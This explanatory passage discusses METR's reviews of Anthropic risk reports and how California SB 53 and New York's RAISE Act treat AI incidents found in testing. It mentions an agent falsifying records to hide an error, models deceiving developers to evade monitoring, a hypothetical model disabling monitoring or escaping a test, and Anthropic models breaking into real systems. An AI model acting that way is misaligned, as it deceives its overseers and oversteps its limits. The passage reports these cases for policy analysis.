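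METR describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

METR later had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know which parts of METR's reasoning they can't check and have to take on trust.

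When METR (2026) updated its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, it published both versions with an appendix on the differences. An evaluator who drops one of the 4 confirmed cases after publication should do the same, so that readers can see the original count and why it changed.

### When a single incident must be reported

California's SB 53 requires some AI developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law, which the online archive AGORA lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

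Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. They include death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's parameters, death or injury from losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

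One kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The falsified records in the example would not qualify, because the evaluator designed the scenarios to elicit them and the agent was hiding a bookkeeping error, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

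But the law excludes only some of what happens in testing. If a model unexpectedly disabled its developer's monitoring during a test of its programming skills, the exception would not seem to apply, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception. The developer would then have to decide whether the behavior showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the law doesn't define. The exception also covers only deception, so if a model escaped from a test and injured someone, the developer would have to report it whatever the test was for.

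Serious incidents can fall outside the definition. Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The break-ins don't appear to meet any part of the definition unless they led to injuries or enormous losses.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed amendments to it in March (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) had reported that lawmakers would rewrite the act largely to match California's language, so New York probably treats behavior in tests as California does. A developer should confirm this against the definitions in section 1420 of the act before relying on it. New York's reporting deadlines are stricter than California's, and IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, sets them out in detail.

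| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it happened, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First annual summary from the state | 2027 | 2028 |

In New York, failing to report can cost a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

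These deadlines don't depend on statistical significance, because developers must report individual events rather than rates. One convincing transcript could start New York's 72-hour reporting period, which may be too short to replay the scenario and rule out innocent explanations. Both states let developers amend a report later, so the first version can describe what the model did and say that the cause is still unknown.

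These reports won't give outsiders the information in the evaluator's table, because both states exempt the reports from public records laws and the annual summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. SB 53 does require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. If they redact anything, they must describe the kind of information removed and justify the redaction as far as they safely can. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That ban probably wouldn't cover the reassuring account of the falsified records, because it doesn't concern a catastrophe.

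The developer has the duty to report, but an outside evaluator who finds something serious doesn't have to wait for the developer to act. Members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents to the state through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.
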